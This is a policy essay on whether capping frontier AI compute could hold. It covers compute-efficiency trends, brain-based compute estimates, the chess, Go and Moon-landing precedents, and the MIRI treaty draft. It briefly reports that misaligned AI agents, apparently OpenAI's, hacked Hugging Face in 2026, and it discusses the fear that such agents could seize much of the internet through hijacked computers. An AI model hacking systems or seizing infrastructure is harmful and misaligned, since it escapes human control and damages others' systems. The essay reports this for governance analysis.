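
Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants leading companies to slow down without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that two things changed his mind that summer. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He fears that within six to twelve months such a group could take over much of the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are finally good enough to study.

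He proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Those governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

The usual objection to a cap is that rivals would take the lead. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Amodei shares part of this concern. He wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and to prevent unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In a November sequel,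 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also runs one of the companies that would benefit if the race slowed and the leaders kept their places.

ChinaTalk argues that the United States would lose some of its lead in a slowdown, but probably not all of it. Each further gain in capability takes several times more compute, so a company that increases its training compute fivefold a year would lose only about five months of progress by giving up half of that compute. If American companies instead delayed their releases, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

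This argument works for a modest slowdown. If American companies acted alone and took a year longer to reach some critical capability, a Chinese developer six and a half months behind, advancing at its present pace, would reach it more than five months before them. If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without American models to follow, the American companies would still arrive first, by a month or two. With a delay of two years, the top of Amodei's range, they would lose the lead in either case, unless the shortage of chips held China back more than it does now.

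An agreement with China would avoid this problem, but *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. Export controls can give American companies more time to slow down safely, though they may make an agreement harder to reach if Chinese leaders see them as an attempt to keep China behind.

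## How little compute an advanced capability could ever need

Even an agreement that included China would come under pressure as methods improved. Whether followers eventually reach a capped frontier depends on how far better methods can reduce the compute a capability needs, as well as how fast. The cap can hold indefinitely if that requirement falls for a few years and then levels off well above what anyone outside the cap can obtain. But if it falls to what a university group can afford, the cap only delays when that group reaches the capability.

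### What a lower limit would do

Suppose training a model as good as Grok 4 will always take some minimum number of operations, whatever the method. Once methods reach that minimum, followers with flat budgets can close the remaining gap only as chips get cheaper. The table shows how long this would take from today if a dollar buys 30% more computation each year and methods reach the minimum by then. The company starts with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the earlier example, and the university group starts with 10²⁰.

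| Minimum compute for a Grok 4-level model | Company | University group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (no further savings) | 19 years | 59 years |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 years | 50 years |
| 5 × 10²³ FLOP | no wait for chips | 32 years |
| 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | no wait for chips | 15 years |

As long as chips keep getting cheaper, even a high minimum compute requirement only delays developers who are behind. A cap that doesn't cover them can keep the capability out of their reach indefinitely only if chip prices and budgets also level off. A cap that covers everyone can work even if they don't, as long as the dangerous capability requires more compute than the cap allows and nobody can hide enough chips to exceed it.

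Nobody has established where the minimum lies. In a 2023 forecasting model, Epoch AI had to assume one. If v is the gain in efficiency that past trends predict and l is the largest gain possible, the model sets the actual gain to

l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

This curve follows the trend at first, then flattens as it approaches the limit l. Epoch AI chose the values of l by polling its own staff. The resulting distribution has a median of about 160,000 times the efficiency of 2023 methods. Its middle 80% runs from under 200 times to about a trillion times, a range so wide that it mostly reflects how unsure the staff were. At the median, a model like GPT-4 would eventually take about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which is the university group's budget.

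### The human brain as a reference point

The brain is the only known system with general intelligence, so the amount of computation it does is evidence about how much is enough. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated that amount for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. His main method multiplies three numbers: the synapses (connections between nerve cells), the signals that cross each one per second, and the FLOP needed to reproduce the effect of a signal. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 signals per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, this gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

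Carlsmith compared this with artificial systems that imitate parts of the visual system, and with an upper bound based on the brain's energy use and the minimum energy computing requires. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 10²¹.

These figures are for running a brain. To roughly estimate the compute needed to train one, we can multiply them by 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, the time in which a person grows up and learns a profession. The costs below use the same prices as the earlier $700 million estimate for repeating Grok 4's training run.

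| Brain's computation per second | Total over 10⁹ seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | $14,000 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.4 million |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 10³⁰ FLOP | $1.4 trillion |

The central figure of 10²⁴ operations is about a quarter of the company's present compute budget and a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. If that figure were right, and if somebody knew how to use the operations as well as a brain does, no cap on the largest training runs would stop medium-sized companies from building human-level systems. The bottom row uses the level that Carlsmith thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed. If that much compute were needed, human-level systems would be out of everybody's reach.

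The multiplication leaves out what evolution supplied in advance. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, mostly rejects the objection that evolution worked like a training process lasting millions of lifetimes, whose results AI developers would have to reproduce. He thinks evolution provided some fine-tuning of the brain's structure, but no more than a small team could work out by trial and error. He also argues that the design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees.

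I don't find the point about the genome decisive. The genome's size limits how long the instructions can be, but finding even a short set can still take an enormous search. Once somebody has published the result, though, followers can use it without repeating the search, as they did with the Transformer.

Carlsmith also warns that his estimate isn't a minimum. The most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's, so the true requirement could be below 10²⁴. All his estimates assume the right software, "which may be very hard to create", and a method that needs little compute doesn't weaken a cap until someone discovers it.

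### Byrnes's argument for a much cheaper method

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects somebody to discover how to build a more brain-like kind of AI, probably within 5 to 25 years, though he stresses that nobody knows. He believes this kind of AI will become fully general and that language models never will. He guesses that developers could train it from scratch with a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022, which is about 2 × 10²² FLOP based on his reference model, GPT-4.

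His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of roughly a hundred million similar units, and he regards it as a single learning method that starts with almost no knowledge. Humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to this design. Nobody knows how it works, so he thinks at least one powerful learning method remains to be discovered.

The low figure comes from revising Carlsmith's estimate downwards. Byrnes thinks 10¹⁴ synapses and one FLOP per signal are better numbers, which give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He expects the requirement to be perhaps a hundred times lower still, because using the brain's learning method directly should take much less compute than simulating its cells, though he says he isn't justifying this further saving. He compares it to emulating the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console. Perfectly accurate emulation strained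 a modern computer a thousand times as fast, while rough emulators ran the same games well on 1990s computers. He therefore treats 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very conservative upper limit. One high-end gaming card from 2023 can perform 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second.

Training would also take little computation relative to use. Raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. Byrnes cites an estimate of several hundred million for the same ratio in AI, apparently extrapolated from language models. If the brain's ratio applied, training one system would take no more computation than running 20 copies of it for a year.

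By my arithmetic, a single such gaming card would need more than seven years for 2 × 10²² operations, so relying on one is a little too optimistic. Byrnes expects developers to use something like ten H100s, which at full speed would finish in about three weeks. Inspectors would have almost no chance of tracking every group of ten chips.

Memory is a weaker part of the argument. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, which would fit in the 16 he had assumed for the card. After a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books, he said he was more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes, which would not fit, but he kept his conclusion. His biggest doubt is that researchers might miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force. In that case general AI would still arrive, but on hardware that governments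 could find.

### Why he distrusts the record of language models

Byrnes also wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the sceptical essay on how fast language models have become more efficient. He thinks the history of language models is a poor guide to a different kind of AI. The relationship between compute and performance already differs between LSTMs and Transformers, and he expects a larger change with the next method.

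Byrnes also attributes the abilities of language models almost entirely to imitating human text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that a good part of their progress has come from better text to imitate. A brain-like system would get its abilities by working things out, so developers wouldn't need to spend years collecting and refining data. Its training runs would also be small enough to repeat constantly. Byrnes guesses that getting from a system nobody takes seriously to one that outperforms people at nearly everything would take 0 to 30 person-years of work, spread over two years at most.

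He thinks the important work is being done by researchers who publish ideas and test them on toy models. If he is right, a frontier cap would not restrict the people who matter most. He expects that tens of thousands of groups would be able to use the method once it was known. Barnett calls such an approach speculative but accepts that it could make limits on training compute obsolete.

Byrnes claims both that language models can't reach general intelligence and that a different method could reach it with very little compute. Language models have improved a great deal since he wrote, which is some evidence against the first claim but has little bearing on the second. Even if frontier companies built general AI using enormous amounts of compute, a method that needs far less might still be undiscovered.

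In a long reply below *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter accepts that a new approach might appear but disputes how it would arrive. The commenter expects researchers to build inefficient versions first, probably combined with language models and run on very large clusters. The commenter also expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. The reply adds that the core of a modern language model could be explained in about 30 pages, yet reaching today's results took years of work.

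The reply gives the example of a system that needs a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime. If a lifetime is 10²⁴ FLOP, that system needs 10²⁷, which is Aguirre's ceiling. If Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² is right, it needs 2 × 10²⁵, about as much as GPT-4. A ceiling could therefore block the early versions only if it were low or if the brain's computation is at the upper end of Carlsmith's range. I think gradual arrival is more likely than sudden arrival, since most methods in this field worked badly before they worked well, but neither side has direct evidence.

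### Reasons to expect a higher limit

A broadly capable model needs a lot of knowledge, and training that knowledge into it takes computation. Training a Transformer takes roughly six operations per parameter per training token, so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, three times Byrnes's budget. To get the same knowledge into a model with 10²⁰ FLOP, developers would have to cut the product of parameters and tokens 600-fold. Choosing better text reduces the number of tokens needed, but at some point any further cut would remove knowledge the model needs.

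Byrnes would answer that intelligence is the ability to figure out things one doesn't yet know. A system that had never encountered cryptocurrency could spend a day reading about it. This is plausible, but reading also takes compute, so some of the compute saved in training would be spent when the system is used. Learning from fewer examples can also take more compute, for instance when a system replays each experience many times or imagines how events might have gone.

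Most known improvements have also been modest. The component tests by Gundlach's team found only small gains, apart from a few large changes such as the Transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that some gains attributed to better methods may come from adding chips. Suppose a company buys more chips and the connections between them become a bottleneck, so the share of the chips' capacity in use falls from 60% to 40%. If engineers get it back to 60%, they may report a 1.5-fold improvement, though the model still takes as many operations as before.

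Byrnes instead takes these modest gains as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach can do with the available data and hardware, so a new approach would also reach its best performance quickly. If he is right, a cap might work well for years while everyone refined the same kind of model, then fail within months of someone discovering a new approach.

Ideas also get harder to find, but this doesn't by itself set a minimum on the compute a capability needs. In the model of research described earlier, efficiency rises without bound even when β is 1. Any amount of compute would therefore eventually be enough, though the wait can become very long, which may be all a government needs.

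### What would show who is right

The most useful thing to measure each year would be the least compute with which anyone can train a model to a fixed, broad standard. That figure should keep falling by a similar factor each year if no limit is near, and by a smaller factor each year if one is. If Byrnes is right, progress should be ordinary until something other than a language model suddenly cuts the figure by several orders of magnitude. If the reply to him is right, the new approach should appear on large clusters first and come to need less compute over several years.

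Compute requirements that are approaching a floor can look for some time like requirements that are falling at a steady rate. Suppose the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold in the first year, and each later year's factor is the square root of the one before, so the total reduction never exceeds 100-fold. After four years, the requirement has fallen 75-fold. A steady threefold fall each year would give 81-fold, and estimates of training compute are often off by more than the difference between these totals. After eight years, the totals are 98-fold and about 6,600-fold.

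The measurement needs a fixed set of secret test questions. Otherwise the series will end as Shah and Scher's forecast did when the index changed. The measurement should also include the teacher model's compute in the total for any distilled model, and report the cost of producing each answer. The falling cost of matching GPT-2 can't replace this measurement, because GPT-2 was a weak model and we can learn little from it about where the compute needed for an advanced capability stops falling.

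If the series flattened, that would be good evidence of a limit for language models, but it wouldn't refute Byrnes, who expects the new method to look unimportant until shortly before it succeeds. If neuroscientists worked out how the cortex learns and a program based on their findings still needed a large data centre, that would count against him. Small systems that learn without anything to imitate might be evidence in his favour. He mentions that children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, and that a language model trained on no grammatical text would not.

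## What happened when the leader stopped in chess, Go and spaceflight

Nobody has frozen frontier AI for long enough to see whether followers overtake it, but leading projects in other fields have stopped while followers were free to continue. IBM gave up computer chess after its win in 1997, DeepMind withdrew its Go program from competition in 2017, and the United States stopped landing people on the Moon in 1972. Followers passed the old leader in chess and very probably in Go, but nobody has landed people on the Moon since.

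### Chess after Deep Blue

In May 1997, Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Kasparov demanded a rematch, but IBM refused and dismantled the machine. Small companies and hobbyists kept writing chess programs for ordinary computers.

| Date | Program | Positions examined per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Deep Blue, supercomputer | 200 million | beat Kasparov 3½–2½ |
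| October 2002 | Deep Fritz, commercial computer | | drew 4–4 with Vladimir Kramnik, then a world champion |
| January 2003 | Deep Junior, commercial computer | 3 million | drew 3–3 with Kasparov |
| December 2006 | Deep Fritz, desktop computer | 8 million | beat Kramnik 4–2 |
| August 2009 | Pocket Fritz 4, mobile phone | under 20,000 | won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9½ out of 10 |

The two draws suggest that ordinary computers had roughly reached Deep Blue's level within six years. By 2006 they had probably passed it, while running at a twenty-fifth of its speed. Deep Blue never played again, so the comparison relies on results against human champions. The phone's result comes from only ten games, against weaker opponents than Kramnik.

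These followers don't seem to have needed IBM. Fritz had already beaten a prototype of Deep Blue at a tournament in 1995. In the Elo system used to rate chess players, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that the best program on a Swedish rating list gained about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. It improved fairly smoothly, with no obvious slowdown after IBM left. However, Deep Blue got most of its strength from special chips, which programmers working on home computers couldn't have copied. The case is therefore weaker evidence about followers who do learn a lot from the leader.

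The followers also learned from each other. Grace quotes Robert Houdart, whose program Houdini was the highest rated at the time, as saying that open-source programs and internet forums had saved him from inventing everything himself. But she found no recent burst of progress in the ratings that sharing could explain.

### How much of the gain came from software

Grace estimates that faster hardware supplied about half of the improvement in chess programs over four decades, though her data are noisy. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) attribute far more of the improvement to hardware in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. Among programs from 1957 to 2019, they find that differences in computing power explain 88% of the variation in strength. A tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, so by their figures growth in computing power accounts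 for about 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained each year.

The two estimates have very different implications for a ban on research into better methods. Desktop programs reached Kasparov's level about nine years after he lost to Deep Blue. If software had stopped improving in 1997, it would have taken about 18 years by Grace's estimate but only ten by Thompson and colleagues'. The latter probably overstates hardware's contribution, because machines and programs improved together and a correlation can't easily separate their effects.

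Running a new chess program on old hardware separates the effect of better software from that of faster computers. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimated in 2020 that Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, would have matched Kasparov on a home computer from 1994. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used measured speeds on old machines and moved the date to 1997, though nobody then knew how to write such a program. Programs of the time needed home computers from about 2006 to play that well, so better software had the same effect as nearly ten years of hardware progress.

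The follow-up found Stockfish's strength on slow machines by having it play against itself with half the thinking time, repeatedly halving that time, and adding up the Elo losses. The first halving lowered its rating by 14 points and the last by 335. Modern software's advantage also shrank on the slowest machines, according to *Measuring hardware overhang*, much as some methods for training language models help little at small scale.

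*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* ran the opposite experiment, giving an old program more computing power. In very fast games, the only kind tested, Stockfish 3 from 2013 needed 32 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13 from 2021 to play equally well. Good home computers became about eight times as fast over those eight years. Software therefore improved by a factor of about 1.54 a year and hardware by 1.3, which together doubled a home computer's effective computing power every year. At that pace, the follower that starts 132 times behind would catch up in about seven years.

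These chess figures all measure the computing power a program uses while it plays. Proposed caps on AI mostly limit training, and figures for training are available from Go.

### Go after AlphaGo

AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat the leading player Lee Sedol in 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. DeepMind then withdrew it from competition but continued its research. Later that year it published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing itself, without studying human games, and then AlphaZero, which also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi.

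DeepMind kept the programs private but described how they worked. Facebook used the description to build a replica, ELF OpenGo, and volunteers pooled their computers to train another, Leela Zero. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) then presented KataGo, which beat ELF in about 60% of their games after far less training. Wu worked at Jane Street, a trading firm, rather than a large AI laboratory.

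| Program | Training hardware | Total chip time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 of Google's TPU chips for several days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 graphics chips for about two weeks | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo in 2019 | about 27 graphics chips for 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |
| KataGo by 2022 | | over 41 GPU-years |

The well-known claim that KataGo cut training compute by a factor of 50 is based on a comparison with ELF, an early replica of DeepMind's method that may have been easy to improve on. Compared with Leela Zero, the reduction was at least tenfold. The reduction compared with DeepMind's own program, AlphaZero, is unknown because AlphaZero used different chips and never played KataGo.

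To see where the saving came from, Wu trained versions of KataGo with one improvement removed at a time. The largest gain, 1.65-fold, came from having the network predict the final score and which player would own each point on the board. A program trained only on wins and losses can't easily identify where on the board it went wrong. Another gain, 1.37-fold, came from searching deeply on only a quarter of the moves in each training game. This let the program finish more games in the same time and still get enough carefully chosen moves to learn from.

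The six measured gains multiply to about 9-fold. Wu thinks this is too low because several of the improvements became more useful as training went on. He attributes part of the remaining difference to engineering. Go-specific methods account for a factor of 2.6, leaving 3.6 for methods that could help elsewhere. Even these may not transfer fully. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest model for training a chess program efficiently, but notes that the best way to divide the computation depends on the game.

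KataGo relied heavily on DeepMind's publications. It used the same basic procedure, in which a neural network guides a search through possible moves and then learns from the result, and its final network was the same size as AlphaZero's. So the Go case shows that followers can do without a leader's continuing progress, finished model and answers to their questions, but not that they could have done without its papers. Leading AI companies now publish much less about their methods than DeepMind did in 2017.

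Better methods brought KataGo to the level of the large projects, but going well beyond that level took much more computation. By the time Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), its developers had trained it for over 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times as many as for the 2019 result. It was the strongest Go program available to the public and far better than any human. It has very probably surpassed the 2017 AlphaGo, although no match can confirm this.

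Wang and colleagues also showed that greater strength hadn't made KataGo reliable. They trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, using less than 14% of KataGo's training computation. The opponent won by luring KataGo into surrounding a group of stones, a position KataGo misjudged, but it lost to human amateurs who played normally. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs. A follower in AI could likewise pass a capped leader on average test scores while its own system still failed badly in unusual situations.

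### The Moon after Apollo

American astronauts landed on the Moon six times between July 1969 and December 1972. Nobody has landed there since, although no treaty or law forbade it and the basic design of the mission was public. The Soviet Union, the only serious rival, built a rocket for a crewed landing, but all four test launches failed and it abandoned the project in the 1970s.

Much of the explanation is cost. Apollo cost about $25 billion at the time, and NASA's spending peaked at more than 4% of the US federal budget. The Saturn V rocket weighed nearly 3,000 tonnes at launch, most of it fuel, and carried three people. Engineers can improve rockets, but they can't cut the energy needed to carry people to the Moon and back by a factor of a thousand, as programmers have done with the computation needed for some tasks. For decades after Apollo, launches also didn't get cheaper nearly as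 fast as computer chips did.

The rewards of landing people on the Moon were also small. The United States had mainly wanted to get there before the Soviet Union, and a country that came second could not be first. Landings brought back valuable scientific samples but earned no money. Robots could do part of the science for much less money, and followers did send them. China landed a robotic craft on the Moon in 2013, India in 2023 and Japan in 2024, and private American companies have done so too.

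Even the United States, the leader, lost its ability to return to the Moon after factories stopped making Saturn V rockets and the engineers retired or moved to other work. A halted AI company would not lose its capability in this way, because it would still have its trained models.

The United States and China both now plan to land people on the Moon. Reusable rockets have made launches cheaper, and the two countries are competing for prestige. If either succeeds, crewed landings will be possible again after more than half a century out of reach.

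### How well the comparisons fit AI

Chess and Go are unusually easy to improve at without a leader, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine who won each one. Of the tasks a general AI system has to do, only mathematics and much of programming come close to allowing this kind of practice.

Chess programmers could also use a single rating to check whether each change had helped. Developers of general AI have many tests, none of which covers everything they want, and a gain on one may come with a loss on another. This makes research slower and more expensive, and makes it harder to tell when a follower has passed the frontier.

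The incentives in AI are much closer to those in computing than to those in the Moon race. Customers already pay for frontier systems, so a follower that matched them could expect revenue even if it came second. In chess, people kept improving engines even after the practical need had gone. Fogelson and colleagues observe that engines beyond a certain strength already have all they need to beat any human. Yet by 2021, Stockfish was 665 Elo points above the highest rating any person had ever reached, and volunteers were still improving it. They could do so because testing a chess program takes little more than a home computer. Improving a frontier AI model can require a data centre, which takes funding as well as enthusiasm.

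AI would resemble the Moon case if the compute needed for an advanced capability stopped falling while it was still high, chips stopped getting cheaper, and investors saw no profit in going further. Costs are now falling and investors are spending heavily. But the comparison could fit better beyond the frozen frontier, where investors would have no leader's sales to help them estimate what the next advance might earn.

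No government forbade others to continue in any of the three cases. The cases therefore resemble a halt at named laboratories, and chess and Go suggest that such a halt would not hold back followers who can still buy chips and do research. The three cases provide much less evidence about a ceiling that applies to everyone. IBM and DeepMind also stopped after winning the matches they had aimed to win, while a capped AI company would stop before earning most of the commercial reward. Its competitors would therefore have more reason to continue than the chess programmers did in 1997.

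## What else would have to be restricted, and how long it could hold

After IBM dismantled Deep Blue, chess programmers could still buy faster computers, try new ideas and share what they learned. A lasting cap on AI would have to restrict all three. The most detailed plan for doing this is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

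They want nearly every country to join, because a smaller group would gain little time. They estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China halted, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### What the MIRI agreement would close off

The simplest way to pass a frozen leader is to train a bigger model. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a thousandth of Aguirre's ceiling and about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Anyone could do a run below 10²² FLOP without approval.

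A developer could also start from an existing model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't take back downloaded copies, but they can make it hard to improve them much, so the draft limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP.

These limits don't work if developers have chips that inspectors don't know about. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in declared facilities. Assuming fairly optimistic speeds, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a group with a small undeclared cluster could do modest work but would take a long time to break the ban. To stop people from combining many small clusters, the draft treats chips with fast connections as one cluster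 and limits their total memory.

Scher and colleagues expect governments to find data centres with 10,000 or more chips fairly easily. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find, so the 16-chip rule would be hard to enforce from the start.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the treaty. If such a country tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project. People could keep using existing models in the declared data centres. One way to allow this while preventing training is to connect the chips with slow cables, since training needs much faster links between chips than running a model does.

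All of these measures limit computing power but leave followers free to look for better methods.

### How fast the limit would have to fall

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so the limit would have to fall at the same rate to hold capability constant. Lowering it from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, a 100-fold cut, would take ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. At the 20-fold annual rate that Scher estimated a month later, it would take 1.5 years. A single H100 can perform 10²² operations in about four months at the speed assumed in the draft, or about ten months at the speed used earlier to estimate the cost of Grok 4's training run.

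The largest cluster that people could keep undeclared would also have to shrink. The last column of the table shows how long it would take before one H100 could train what 16 H100s can train at the start.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit falls from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | One H100 replaces 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2×, research almost stopped | 25 years | 15 years |
| 1.57×, rate measured on small models | 10 years | 6.1 years |
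| 3× | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 20× | 1.5 years | 11 months |

At the threefold rate, governments would have to track individual chips within three years, although they might not be able to find even clusters of 16 now. Next, they would have to track home computers. The high-end gaming card in Byrnes's example is about 1/190 as fast as 16 H100s, and progress at the same rate would make up that difference in under five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

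Lowering the limit also takes repeated political agreement. The head of the treaty's technical body could change it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. A country that regretted joining could refuse the next reduction, and the cap would weaken without anyone breaking the treaty.

These dates are too pessimistic if governments will accept others matching models that already exist. Grok 4's training run was 500 times larger than the proposed limit. A run at the limit would match it after about 5.7 years if progress is threefold a year, or 2.1 years if it is 20-fold. Getting beyond existing models would probably be slower, since the fastest measured rates include gains from copying. The limit could therefore stay unchanged for some years, but only if existing models are safe for anyone to have. That became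 harder to believe after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Why the agreement restricts research

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research. Steady progress would gradually make the compute limit useless. A single discovery could do so suddenly, and they cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, about as much as two years of normal progress would. A different approach to AI might also need far less compute, as Byrnes expects.

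The limits on chips would do little to prevent discoveries like the Transformer. The experiments in the paper that introduced it took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could repeat them in under an hour, and the draft would not require anyone to get permission first.

The draft therefore restricts research on four subjects: better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered chips, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make them. Some of this work could continue under supervision, but countries would ban the rest, along with publishing, teaching or funding it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

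Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in such a run, they would have evidence of forbidden research. The draft counts ways of generating training data as methods, so the list could also exclude distillation.

Barnett also expects lasting restraint to require some limits on research. In *The Closing Window*, he lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He calls losing track of existing chips difficult to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Governments can search for hidden chips and confiscate them, but they can't make researchers forget a published method. If they wait five years to impose a cap, they may still be able to find most of the chips, but everyone will already have the methods discovered in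 the meantime.

### The cost to scientific freedom

Scher and his co-authors accept that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They hope to confine the damage mostly to AI. But a better way to train a general model is often a better way to train a medical one too, so officials would often have to judge research by its intended use. Researchers who couldn't tell in advance whether their work was legal might avoid whole subjects.

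There are precedents for controlling dangerous knowledge. Under a 1946 US law, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. It is unclear whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have settled the question. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Scher and colleagues point out that such precedents show only that governments or scientists can adopt similar rules, not that the rules would work for AI.

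Another objection is that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and inspect computers. Supporters of a cap reply that superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom, because it could give enormous power to the few people who controlled it. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close but much weaker if it is decades away, since the government would have the surveillance powers in the meantime.

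### Checking what researchers do

The draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. People who reported secret projects could get asylum in another country.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI. A government could keep in touch with 5,000 people but not tens of millions. But useful ideas also come from outside the leading companies, as when Kimi K2's developers adopted a training method from the NanoGPT speedrun.

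Researchers could also move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Barnett adds that a state might refuse to let foreign inspectors into a classified research programme, and that a state without one might be unable to prove it. But he thinks a government would struggle to recruit many leading researchers into a secret project without anyone noticing, which would help inspectors. They would lose that advantage if AI systems could do the research themselves.

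### Whether a firm cap makes research limits unnecessary

Forethought argues that a hard compute cap would hold better than the threefold rate implies. If so, research limits are less necessary than the MIRI draft assumes. If progress at fixed compute is closer to 1.57-fold a year than threefold, the limit takes ten years instead of four to fall to 10²² FLOP. The cap itself would also slow research, because researchers would have less compute for experiments.

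This objection weakens the argument from steady progress much more than the other two reasons, since a discovery as important as the Transformer could still arrive without warning, and a brain-like method might need little compute from the start. The case for banning research depends heavily on how likely such a surprise is. A government that thought it unlikely could supervise research instead, and keep the power to ban a line of work that began to cut compute requirements quickly. It would have to accept that a method might spread before officials recognised its importance.

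### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes almost the opposite treatment of compute. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor reports that the plan includes a temporary pause in frontier research by the United States and China. Training runs would then grow a millionfold by 2035 while governments slowed progress in methods, but Forethought doubts this combination would work. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo presents the plan as a proposal rather than a prediction.

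A millionfold increase over nine years is about 4.6-fold a year, close to the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute since 2020. Almost all of the slowdown would therefore have to come from slower improvement in methods. If methods had been improving threefold a year and stopped completely, the leaders' effective compute would still grow 4.6-fold a year instead of about 14-fold.

This approach is attractive because governments can count chips and see large data centres, while ideas spread easily. If most progress comes from enormous training runs, governments can anticipate it, and a follower with a small budget can't reproduce it. The follower would then fall further behind each year, rather than catching up as it would under a freeze.

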